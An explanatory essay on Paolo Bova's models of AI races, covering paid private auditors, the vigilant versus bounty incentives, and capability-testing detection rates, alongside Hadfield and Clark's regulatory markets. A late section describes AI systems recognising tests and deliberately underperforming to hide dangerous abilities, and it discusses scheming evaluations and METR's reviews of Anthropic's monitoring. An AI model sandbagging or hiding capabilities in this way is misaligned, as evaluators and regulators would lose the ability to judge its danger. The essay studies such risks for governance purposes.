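# Paolo Bova on private regulators, auditors and incentives in AI races

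## What problem in AI races is Bova trying to solve?

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be first to build a powerful new AI system, and each can go faster by skipping safety work. People who study AI governance worry that the pressure to win may push developers into risks that none of them would take if they could all slow down together. One proposed remedy is auditing, in which an outside body checks how a company develops its systems, and a company that skips safety work loses time, money or its place in the market.

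Paolo Bova is an economist by training who builds mathematical models of these races and of policies that might make them safer. He works mostly with Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han at Teesside University in England. His main claim, made with them in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), is that private auditors can deter unsafe development if governments pay them by default and take the payment back when they miss a violation. If governments pay only for violations caught, the auditing market collapses. (The three wrote "private regulators" in 2023 and changed it to "auditors" in the 2024 journal version.) The claim depends on a particular model of the race, which Bova took from earlier work and extended.

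According to the Foresight Institute's short early profile, *Paolo Bova*, Bova graduated in economics from Cambridge in 2019 and was about to start a doctorate at Teesside on the dynamics of AI safety development. He belongs to Modeling Cooperation, a small independent group of researchers and software engineers formed in 2019. Its more recent funding appeal, *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance*, describes his thesis as a study of how early warning systems can de-escalate AI competition.

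Bova briefly explains his motives in the Future of Life Institute's *Paolo Bova*. He writes that strong competitive pressure could leave little time to govern transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change most of life and society more or less irreversibly). He thinks good governance would give people more time to find and spread solutions. He does not mention auditors there, and the one post on his forum profile is about something else, so the evidence for his views on auditing comes from papers he wrote with others.

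### The race model

Bova's models descend from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out that earlier model in full. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, losing is 40% as bad. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4, and so a 60% chance of disaster. Disaster is therefore more likely when the race is close, and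 teams that know more about each other can take more risk.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), objected that this model leaves out how teams change their strategies over time and how rewards and punishments might influence them. With Francisco Santos, they then built the AI race model that Bova uses, in *To regulate or not* (2019; journal version 2020). In it, two developers compete for a large prize, B. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe developer works faster by a factor of s, the speed advantage, and needs only W/s rounds. Safe developers pay a small cost each round, and both kinds earn a little from intermediate products. Whoever finishes first takes B, and developers who tie split it. An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned.

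### The dilemma zone

If the prize B is large enough, the small costs and earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers split the prize after W rounds, so each averages B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they reach it s times sooner and keep it only if they escape disaster, so each can expect (1 − risk) × sB/(2W) per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize and can expect (1 − risk) × sB/W per round, while the safe one gets almost nothing.

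Society, which in this model means the developers' average payoff, does better with everyone safe when B/2W exceeds (1 − risk) × sB/2W. Cancel the common terms and the condition is

risk > 1 − 1/s.

What developers actually do depends on a different comparison, which game theorists call risk dominance: which strategy pays better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe? Safety earns B/2W in one case and roughly zero in the other. Recklessness earns (1 − risk) × sB/W in one and (1 − risk) × sB/2W in the other, which add up to (1 − risk) × 3sB/2W. Safety wins only when

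risk > 1 − 1/(3s).

The dilemma zone lies between the two thresholds, where society prefers safe development but competition leads companies to be unsafe. If skipping safety makes a company one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the zone runs from a risk of about 33% to about 78%. Bova and his co-authors illustrate their auditing results with a case in this zone, where s = 1.5, the risk is 60%, and B/W = 100. Without the small terms, the payoffs per round in the original race are as follows.

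| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

A company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. If the risk rises to 70%, the bottom row falls to 45 and 22.5. A company that is sure its rival will be safe now does better by being safe too, but one that is unsure still does better by being unsafe. The problem in the upper part of the zone, from about 67% to 78%, is therefore trust. In the lower part, companies gain by being unsafe even when they trust their rival to be safe.

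Both Bova and colleagues and the journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), misprint these thresholds. They define p as one minus the risk, then state that society prefers safety when p > 1/s and that companies choose it when p > 1/(3s). The inequalities should be reversed, to p < 1/s and p < 1/(3s). As printed, they leave no dilemma zone, since any p above 1/s is also above 1/(3s). The surrounding prose has the direction right, and the 60% example falls in the zone only with the signs corrected. Their payoff table also appears to lack a factor of s in the entry for an unsafe company facing a safe one, so the derivation above follows Han and colleagues.

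Regulation is less useful outside the zone. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that companies choose safety on their own. Below 33%, taking the risk produces more welfare in the model, so Bova and his co-authors call slowing companies down "overregulation". A government must guess which region it is in. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues point out that the data needed to estimate risk and speed are usually missing early in a technology's life, when rules would have the most effect.

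With five developers instead of two, the zone's upper edge rises from 78% to 94%, because a bigger field is more likely to contain at least one reckless developer, who then wins. If the prize is so distant that everyday earnings matter more, the dilemma can reverse, with companies playing safe when taking risks would score higher on the model's welfare measure. Bova's argument about auditors concerns races where the prize is big and within reach.

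The model measures society's welfare by adding up only the developers' payoffs, though. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues let the damage spread to rivals and found the same thresholds when the prize is large, but their version still leaves out harm to the public. Bova and colleagues concede that the simplification looks inaccurate, and they test versions with harm to outsiders. Counting that harm lowers the level of risk at which society should want safety, so some of what counts as overregulation in the basic model would be prudent.

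Bova's biggest change to the model is to detection. In the original, an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its earnings for that round. This loss is trivial beside a huge prize, so neither threshold depends on the chance of being caught. In Bova's extension, a developer that gets caught must slow to a fraction of the safe speed (half, in most of his examples). It can then lose the race, which gives an auditor something to threaten it with.

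### Predicting behaviour by imitation

The thresholds show which strategy has the advantage. To predict how often companies use it, Han and Bova use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating their best move.

Han and colleagues model a population of a hundred developers. Now and then one developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The chance of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other earns and β sets how strongly earnings drive imitation. At β = 0, the chance is one half whatever the gap. Their usual value is β = 0.1. At that value, if everyone is safe and earns about 50, and one developer then turns unsafe and earns 60, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one will copy it roughly three times in four.

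Developers also experiment at random, but the model assumes experiments are so rare that each one either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next begins. The population therefore spends nearly all its time in uniform states, such as everyone safe or everyone unsafe. For each pair of states, one can compute the chance that a lone experimenter converts the whole population, and then use those chances to compute the share of time spent in each state over the very long run. The model predicts these shares but not how long the population takes to reach them. At s = 1.5, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development dominates when the risk is 60%. When the risk is 90%, safe developers dominate, together with developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Bova's version has six uniform states because it combines two kinds of auditor with three kinds of company. High-quality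 auditors pay for the tools and staff needed to evaluate the newest AI systems, and low-quality auditors don't. Companies are always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they see that their auditor is high-quality.

Bova and colleagues justify using this method for a handful of very large companies by arguing that even a few companies face many possible applications of AI, that companies do not know what a new technology is worth, and that auditors do not know how hard it will be to evaluate. Given this uncertainty, Bova and colleagues expect both groups to try things and copy whoever does well. They concede in a footnote that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less inclined to learn by imitation, but defend the method as a useful first approximation.

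This concession matters less than it might seem, because in the example above, a perfectly calculating company in a single race would choose to be unsafe at any risk from 33% to 67%, just as an imitator would. They differ in the trust region just above that range, where far-sighted companies might settle on safety but imitators would not. Market size is a separate concern, because the standard auditing model assumes 50 AI companies, and paying auditors did less good when Bova et al. cut the number to around ten.

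### Does competition really make AI more dangerous?

All of this assumes that rivalry pushes developers towards recklessness. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model built on quite different foundations. In the model, each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the winning system is more likely to bring catastrophe. Past a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company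 whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In the paper, extra resources always end the race sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at that critical number of companies. With few companies in the race, more money for each may make it safer. If one company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, whereas in Han's two-player race a lone safe developer loses. Bova's model can't show either effect, because companies choose only between safe and unsafe development, and the speed advantage of being unsafe is fixed. A government that relied on his model alone could overlook mergers or public funding as ways to reduce the danger.

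Leonard Dung and a co-author pose a more direct challenge in their draft *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing is not in the major players' self-interest, because those who favour it underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. In the race model, this would mean that the true risk is higher and B smaller than racers suppose. They may well be right about what developers should conclude, but developers who go on believing in a huge prize and a tolerable risk will still behave as the model predicts.

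### Bova's earlier answers

Before he studied auditors, Bova studied the Windfall Clause, which would reduce the reward for winning an AI race. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 as a pledge by AI companies to give a large share of any extreme future profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added it to the Armstrong model. The more the winner must give away, the less a company gains by beating a rival, and the more safety precautions the leader can take.

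Whether companies would sign depends on how much they dislike the donation and how dangerous the race is without a pledge. For two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of about 23% without a pledge. The race is then worth about 0.58 to each company, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and disaster 0. If both pledge everything, neither has a reason to cut corners, and the risk of disaster disappears. Each then gets 1 minus its distaste for the donation, measured on the same scale as enmity, so it is better off signing if that distaste is below about 0.42. With five companies, the risk without a pledge rises to 45%, which raises the limit to about 0.67. Companies would then sign even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory.

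Even a company that learns mid-race that it is ahead usually prefers the existing pledge to none, though it would often like a weaker one. In calculating the payoffs, Bova and his co-authors assume that the winner pays, but a company that has just won a race for transformative AI may be strong enough to obstruct any court that tries to enforce the pledge. They acknowledge this and reply that companies have a powerful incentive to find credible ways of committing themselves, but they do not model those ways. The pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs.

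In his other early project, Bova examined whether better safety technology alone could solve the problem. He developed the Safety-Performance Tradeoff model with Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explained it to a general audience in August 2022. Companies in this model choose how much safety to give up for a more capable system. A breakthrough in safety research makes any given level of performance safer, but it also makes higher performance less dangerous to attempt, and competition pushes companies to attempt it. Economists call this risk compensation. It usually offsets part of the safety benefit of seatbelts, but in an AI race it can offset the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

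Safety advances do reduce risk, however, when a company is already so close to the limits of performance that going further would cost too much. Oddly, this means small advances help most with companies that care little about safety, because they are the ones near the limit. More cautious companies can still use the gain to go faster. Modeling Cooperation concluded that technical safety research may not be enough without deliberate choices about how to deploy and govern it. Seven months later, Bova, Di Stefano and Han posted their model of private auditors, who would not depend on companies volunteering.

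## How far does his work support Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets?

Bova and his co-authors built their auditing model around a 2019 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark suggested that governments make AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Bova's model supports the part of the proposal about deterrence. It is much less useful on competition between regulators or democratic control, which Hadfield and Clark consider just as important.

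### The proposal

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that governments move too slowly and have too little money to keep up with AI, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. They also saw the pressure to race as a reason for regulation. They wanted regulation to be as smart as the AI it covers, independent of industry and workable across borders, and they thought a market could attract the money and talent for this. Their worked example, attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones, was fairly modest.

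*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the current version of the proposal, extends to the most advanced AI models and bases its case on two deficits. The technical deficit is a lack of precise requirements. Under Canadian rules, a plush toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Western regulators can't yet define "fair" or "robust" that precisely for AI developers.

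Governments hope industry standards bodies will fill this gap. Relying on them creates the democratic deficit, because engineers who mostly work for the companies concerned make political choices, such as what counts as discrimination, and voters cannot hold them to account. The public can't easily access the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

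In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch. The regulator works out the technical requirements, checks that its clients meet them and can fine those that don't. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because any that misses the government's target may lose its licence.

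Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that someone uses an advanced model to make biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model does not make it easier for non-state groups to produce certain toxins. The experts would start with that general principle and add detail as they learned from evaluating the first licence holders.

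*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents regulatory markets alongside compulsory registration of frontier models and autonomous AI agents. Model developers would confidentially tell the government what data and computing power they used, what tests they ran and what they know about the risks. Such a register would help a government supervise private regulators, but it would contain only what developers already know and honestly report.

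### What Bova's model adds

Bova and colleagues discuss Hadfield and Clark's proposal at length, but Hadfield and Clark's 2026 article doesn't mention Bova, even in its 219 footnotes. It therefore doesn't respond to his warning about how to pay auditors. Hadfield and Clark expect companies' fees to cover at least part of the cost of regulation, and they rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep regulators honest.

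That threat resembles Bova's vigilant incentive, in which the government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. Similarly, a licensed regulator collects fees and loses them if it fails. Judging regulators by outcomes also avoids the problem with what Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, a government payment made only when an auditor catches unsafe behaviour. Good auditing that deters violations leaves nothing to catch, so the bounties stop, whereas a licensed regulator whose clients all behave well keeps its income. Neither Bova and his co-authors nor Hadfield and Clark draw this comparison, but if it holds, Bova's result supports the central idea of regulatory markets, that private overseers can deter unsafe work if they have enough to lose.

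Hadfield and Clark want competition to make regulation cheaper, but this could weaken regulators' incentive to audit well. In Bova's model, the money at stake must exceed the extra cost of high-quality auditing. If competition pushes fees down to the cost of doing the job well, a good regulator earns almost no profit, so losing its licence costs it little. A government might have to limit price competition or, as Bova proposes, add a payment of its own.

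Bova's model can't show how serious this problem is, because its auditors don't compete for clients. The model matches each company with an auditor and fixes the difference in profit between good and bad auditing in advance. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out what determines competition between regulators and how to keep that competition aligned with democratic values. The second omission is Hadfield and Clark's democratic deficit. The model also leaves out most of the technical deficit, since its high-quality auditors pay for a fixed detection rate (the probability of discovering that a company is developing AI unsafely) and never invent better methods.

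In their 2023 preprint, Bova and colleagues called the arrangement a regulatory market and described private regulators that might fine companies and revoke licences. In the 2024 article, they call it an "auditing ecosystem" and drop that description, although the payoffs are the same. They explain that it is more natural to think of auditors as detecting unsafe behaviour, whereas certifiers and standards bodies may only make such behaviour easier to spot. They still expect much of the model to apply to regulatory markets. The newer name fits better, since detection is nearly all the model's auditors do.

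### When auditing does harm

A market that deters unsafe work can also overregulate, by slowing companies down where, in the model, the risk is worth taking. Bova and colleagues try to limit this through the detection rate and the size of the government's payment, g.

They find that a detection rate of about 0.6 works best. Their payoffs show why, once the missing factor of s is restored. Suppose that B/W is 100, that a company must slow to half the safe speed if an auditor catches it, and that the small costs and earnings don't matter. At a detection rate of 0.6, a safe company earns 50 against a safe rival and 40 against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns (1 − risk) × 40s + 20 against a safe rival and (1 − risk) × 32s + 6 against an unsafe one. Adding up each side, safety has the advantage when 90 exceeds (1 − risk) × 72s + 26, or

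risk > 1 − 0.89/s.

Society prefers safety when risk > 1 − 1/s, so the two thresholds nearly match. They would be equal at a detection rate of about 0.65. The same calculation gives the following thresholds for other detection rates.

| | s = 1.5 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Society prefers safety above a risk of** | 33% | 75% |
| **Companies choose safety above, with no auditing** | 78% | 92% |
| **Companies choose safety above, at a detection rate of 0.6** | 41% | 78% |
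| **Companies choose safety above, at a detection rate of 0.9** | 0% | 15% |

An auditor that catches nine in ten unsafe companies would therefore make companies play safe even when the risk is far below the level at which safety is preferable in the model. Bova and colleagues still advise governments to encourage the highest detection rate possible, because they expect high rates to be hard to achieve for new technology. If the rate turns out to be very high, they recommend lighter penalties.

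The payment, g, involves a similar trade-off. The model sets the extra cost of high-quality auditing at 1, so auditors won't invest in it unless g is above 1. Expected welfare jumps as g passes that point. If g is much higher, auditors keep investing even where companies stay unsafe anyway, and they slow down companies that are better left alone in the model. Bova and colleagues mostly use 1.2, and accept some unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone in exchange for less overregulation.

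It is unclear where "much higher" begins. Under the printed payoffs, a high-quality auditor facing companies that are always unsafe keeps its payment with a probability of 0.36, the square of the detection rate. Investing is therefore worthwhile only if g is above about 2.8. But the authors report that auditors already invest in this situation when g is 2. That would make sense if the probability were 0.6, the detection rate itself, because the threshold would then be about 1.7.

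Bova and colleagues give what they call a purely illustrative example to show how much depends on beliefs about risk. They suppose that large language models such as GPT-4 carry around a 50% risk of disaster, through misinformation, and that skipping safety makes development about four times as fast. At that speed, the dilemma zone covers risks from 75% to about 92%. The assumed risk is below that range, so auditing would mainly bring overregulation. This strange result follows from counting only the developers' earnings. Going four times as fast with half the chance of keeping the prize doubles their expected payoff per round.

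Bova and colleagues note in a footnote to the preprint that more cases would fall in the dilemma zone if faster development were also riskier. When they add harms to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit to society of getting new AI as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare across a much wider range of cases. Once such harms are large enough, they no longer treat overregulation as an important concern.

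The conclusion about the language-model example may still hold if we count harm to outsiders. Suppose, as the simplest reading, that a disaster harms outsiders by the equivalent of 20% of the prize. At s = 4, the level of risk above which society prefers safety falls from 75% to about 63%, still above the example's 50%. The harm would have to reach half the prize before society preferred safety at that risk. If the harm were ten times the prize, which is easy to imagine for a catastrophe, society would prefer safety at any risk above about 7%.

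### Would a government agency do better?

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government agency that inspects companies itself at the same detection rate of 0.6. The agency makes companies safer because it always stays high-quality, whereas private auditors in the model sometimes become complacent and let unsafe behaviour return. Bova and colleagues report that the agency removes all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. Outside the zone, however, it keeps catching and slowing companies that, in the model, are better left alone, and welfare falls heavily. Private auditors stop investing there because they can neither deter the companies nor catch enough of them to keep their payments. Bova and colleagues consider the possibility that auditors fail in this way an important safeguard when nobody knows how large the risks are.

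But the agency does worse largely because in the model it can never stop inspecting. A real agency could cut back its inspections, or a legislature could give it an expiry date. The vigilant incentive already requires the government to find out which unsafe companies the auditors missed, and a government that knows this can also see when its own inspections are failing to change behaviour.

The result also depends on how much weight each level of risk gets. When choosing g and the detection rate, Bova and colleagues average welfare evenly over all risks from 0 to 100% and all speed advantages from 1 to 5. By the thresholds above, society prefers risk-taking in about 60% of that range, and the dilemma zone covers only about 27%. Their comparison of auditors with the agency maps welfare across risks and speeds without assigning probabilities to them, so someone who thinks the dangerous cases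 are more likely could reasonably prefer the agency.

Large harms to outsiders could reverse the ranking, though this is an inference that the authors do not test. Such harms change what society wants but, as they note in the preprint, not how companies respond to auditors. In the language-model example, if a disaster harmed outsiders by as much as the whole prize is worth, society would prefer safety above a risk of about 38%, but companies facing a good auditor would choose it only above 78%. At a risk of 50%, private auditors with a g of 1.2 would give up even though society would prefer safety. The agency would still catch 60% of unsafe companies, and in the model a company that has been caught no longer risks a disaster.

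Bova and colleagues conclude that auditors and government regulation complement each other. Governments set the targets, and the vigilant incentive works only if governments know enough about the newest AI to check the auditors' work. Hadfield and Clark agree that supervision needs public money and technical staff, though they hope it will need less of both than regulating every company directly.

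### Capture, buyouts and borders

Bova and his co-authors worry about several dangers that their equations leave out. One is regulatory capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee. Auditors and AI developers often share training and professional networks, and a company racing for a huge prize could offer an auditor more than any government would. Bova and his co-authors warn that captured auditing may be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise act.

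They reply that a thriving market would have many auditors with overlapping duties, and that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. This helps if several auditors examine each company. In Hadfield and Clark's market, though, a company chooses its regulator, so it may need to win over only one. Hadfield and Clark rely instead on rivals, which have a reason to expose a regulator that cheats, and on government, which can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. They also admit that their design can't supply the political will to revoke a licence. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight, and the US aviation regulator's supervision of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

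Buyouts could weaken the market by reducing independence and the pressure to innovate, whether large auditors buy smaller rivals or AI companies buy promising start-ups. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise new entrants. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference in their model, but they expect it would if auditors competed with one another. Hadfield and Clark also see a difficulty if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because those companies may not provide enough business to keep several regulators going.

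National differences break the model's assumption that high-quality auditors affect all companies equally. Bova and colleagues doubt that large economies will enforce rules that put them behind their rivals. Hadfield and Clark are more hopeful because a private regulator could hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each one's targets. A company could then reach many markets through one regulator without those countries agreeing on standards. That would reduce paperwork and give companies a reason to comply wherever they want to sell. It would have less effect on a company that develops its system under lax rules and cares more about winning the race than about foreign sales.

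The way other dangerous industries divide auditing between public and private bodies is some guide to what private auditors can do. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in sectors such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies did more of the work where risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies helped to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies assessed the auditors.

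For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private companies could audit management and security, and test models from the outside, under public oversight. They estimate that public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Their study describes how regimes are organised but doesn't measure which ones work, so it can't prove that public auditors would do better. Still, their recommendation is consistent with two of Bova's own results. Private auditing weakens when there are few AI companies, and overregulation matters less when outsiders stand to lose a lot, and both conditions apply to the most advanced AI.

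### Starting with voluntary audits

Clark and Hadfield suggested that a regulatory market could start with voluntary industry efforts, in which no company would have to hire an auditor, before governments took over supervision. Bova and colleagues also see a use for voluntary safety agreements, which auditors could make more credible by catching companies that break them. But they warn that these agreements can't replace government targets, because companies have no reason to allow for harm to outsiders when they write them.

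Whether voluntary auditing deters violations will depend on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and what happens when they miss a violation. If companies choose their auditors and can freely replace them, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient, which Bova's payments are meant to overcome. A public body could assign the auditors instead, or the government could pay them and reclaim the money if they missed a violation, but it would then need its own way to find what they had missed.

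## Can auditors detect the danger, and who checks the auditors?

Auditing works best in Bova's model at a detection rate of about 0.6, but nobody knows what rate real auditors would reach. It would be hard to learn from experience, because an auditor that has caught six unsafe companies may not know whether there were seven or sixty. And if auditing works, most companies behave, which leaves few violations to learn from. The vigilant incentive assumes that missed violations come to light, which would help auditors estimate how many they miss but wouldn't solve the shortage of violations.

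In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the tests that evaluators use to check whether an AI system can, for example, deceive people, do AI research on its own or help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Capability tests measure what a company's system can do, but the auditing model needs auditors to discover when a company is working unsafely. A company may handle a dangerous system carefully, or skip safety work on a harmless one. Still, an auditor that can't tell how dangerous a system is will struggle to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

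### How the testing model works

Bova and his co-authors place all tests on a single scale of severity, y. The sensitivity of the tests at each level, r(y), measures how readily they detect a real danger. Tests for dangers beyond the system's true level always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test detects, which makes it a lower bound on the system's true level of danger.

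The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than a given level ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to the true level of danger.

The estimate stays at or below ŷ only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses. The exponential comes from dividing that gap into thin slices of width du. The tests in each slice miss with a probability of about 1 − r du, and multiplying these probabilities gives the formula. The sensitivity r is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At r = 2, the tests covering one unit of the scale have about a 14% chance of all missing.

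Suppose a system's true danger is 3 and r = 2 throughout. The estimate then falls short by about 1/r, or 0.5, on average. If a government has set a danger threshold at 2.5, the tests between 2.5 and 3 all miss with probability exp(−2 × 0.5), or 37%, so the chance of noticing that the system has crossed the threshold is about 63%. Now suppose nobody has built any tests above 2. The average shortfall rises to about 1.5, and the chance of noticing the crossing is zero, however good the lower tests are.

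The auditing model uses a single detection rate, but detection depends on how far a system has gone past the threshold. In the example, the system is 0.5 units past it. The evaluator would notice 18% of the time if the system were 0.1 units past, and 86% of the time if it were a full unit past. A company seeking an edge could go slightly over the threshold with little chance that an auditor would notice.

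### When testing falls behind

Bova and his co-authors run illustrative cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Danger rises by one unit with each step of AI progress. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5). For levels above 6, they then lower the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1, as if evaluators had run out of money to design harder tests.

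| | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of never noticing the crossing, with steady testing** | almost none | just under 10% |
| **Average delay when evaluators do notice** | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| **Chance of never noticing, if testing drops off at 6** | about 10% | about 40% |
| **Average delay when evaluators do notice** | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

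Even fairly weak tests do well as long as they cover the whole range. When coverage drops off, the average delay for the weaker tests gets shorter, because evaluators now miss entirely the crossings they would have noticed late. Someone who looked only at the delay would think testing had improved. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, evaluators using either set of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

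Competition makes this kind of drop more likely. A company that releases first gains users, and those users attract others. If a company can guess when a rival will release, it has an informal deadline for finishing its tests. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay for extensive tests at first and then cut back as the rewards of capability grow, unless outside evaluators step in. They base this assumption on earlier race models, rather than deriving the decline from companies' choices, and simulate what follows.

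In the simulation, estimates of danger become more accurate at first because early funding has paid for tests somewhat ahead of current systems. Then the systems overtake the tests, the tests' sensitivity falls sharply, and the estimates develop a large error just past the threshold. By then people may have concluded that the dangers are well understood. Releasing a system gives outsiders more time to test it, but companies also compete to look safe, which encourages tests of risks that tend to fall as systems improve. The simulation gives some support to funding auditors independently of the companies, although it does not compare ways of paying them.

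Bova and his co-authors also recommend that evaluators with a limited budget divide it in each period between the current frontier and more severe dangers, though they don't work out the proportions. Testing only for dangers slightly beyond the latest systems is risky because each estimate guides the choice of the next tests. If an estimate is too low, evaluators will aim the next tests too low as well, and the errors build up. If they test only around a distant threshold, nobody sees danger rising towards it. Governments may then feel safe, cut funding or leave too little time to prepare, and serious harm may be possible below the threshold. Evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time and know less about how fast danger is rising.

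They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to scale up in smaller steps if past tests have underestimated danger and more capable systems are about to arrive. This would allow more time for testing, but it would also slow companies down because of a danger nobody has yet measured.

### Systems that resist testing

Bova and colleagues warn that advanced systems may respond to being tested, unlike the system the tests have measured so far. An AI system may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills if it recognises the test and being found dangerous would frustrate its aims. Developers who train away every dangerous behaviour they see may also accidentally produce a system that has similar abilities but shows them less. Old tests would then lose their value, and evaluators might think systems were becoming safer when they were becoming more dangerous.

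The formula doesn't capture this problem well because it treats misses on different tests as independent, so more tests always help. In the example, raising r from 2 to 4 increases the chance of noticing the crossing from 63% to 86%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the system hides its abilities on every relevant test. The figures then fall to 32% and 43%, and no number of similar tests can raise the chance above 50%. Auditors would need a different kind of evidence, such as from the system's internal workings or its behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.

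Bova and his co-authors do not estimate r for any real test. They consider Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which an AI system deceives people to pursue its own aims, and tests of software and research skills by METR, an independent evaluator. Both organizations report how often systems did particular things. Turning those results into sensitivities would require knowing how often the tests raise false alarms, how their misses change as systems improve, and how to combine several sets of tests. Evaluators could learn some of this by checking each test against known cases. Without such experiments, the model can compare testing strategies but can't supply a detection rate for the auditing model.

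### What METR could and couldn't rule out

METR's work on Anthropic illustrates how much an outside reviewer can establish. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour everywhere. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, be better at acting covertly, and change suddenly as they grow. Bova and his co-authors had identified much the same weaknesses two years earlier.

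Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

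In the testing model's terms, they relied more on the true danger being low than on the tests being sensitive. That is a good reason to think current models are safe, but it weakens with each improvement in capability.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, an auditor that needs a company's permission to publish is a poor deterrent, since the company has most reason to refuse when the findings are bad. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

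METR had much more access for two reports it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Bova worries that such crossings will be detected late or missed, and months later even a well-informed reviewer could say only that this one was plausible.

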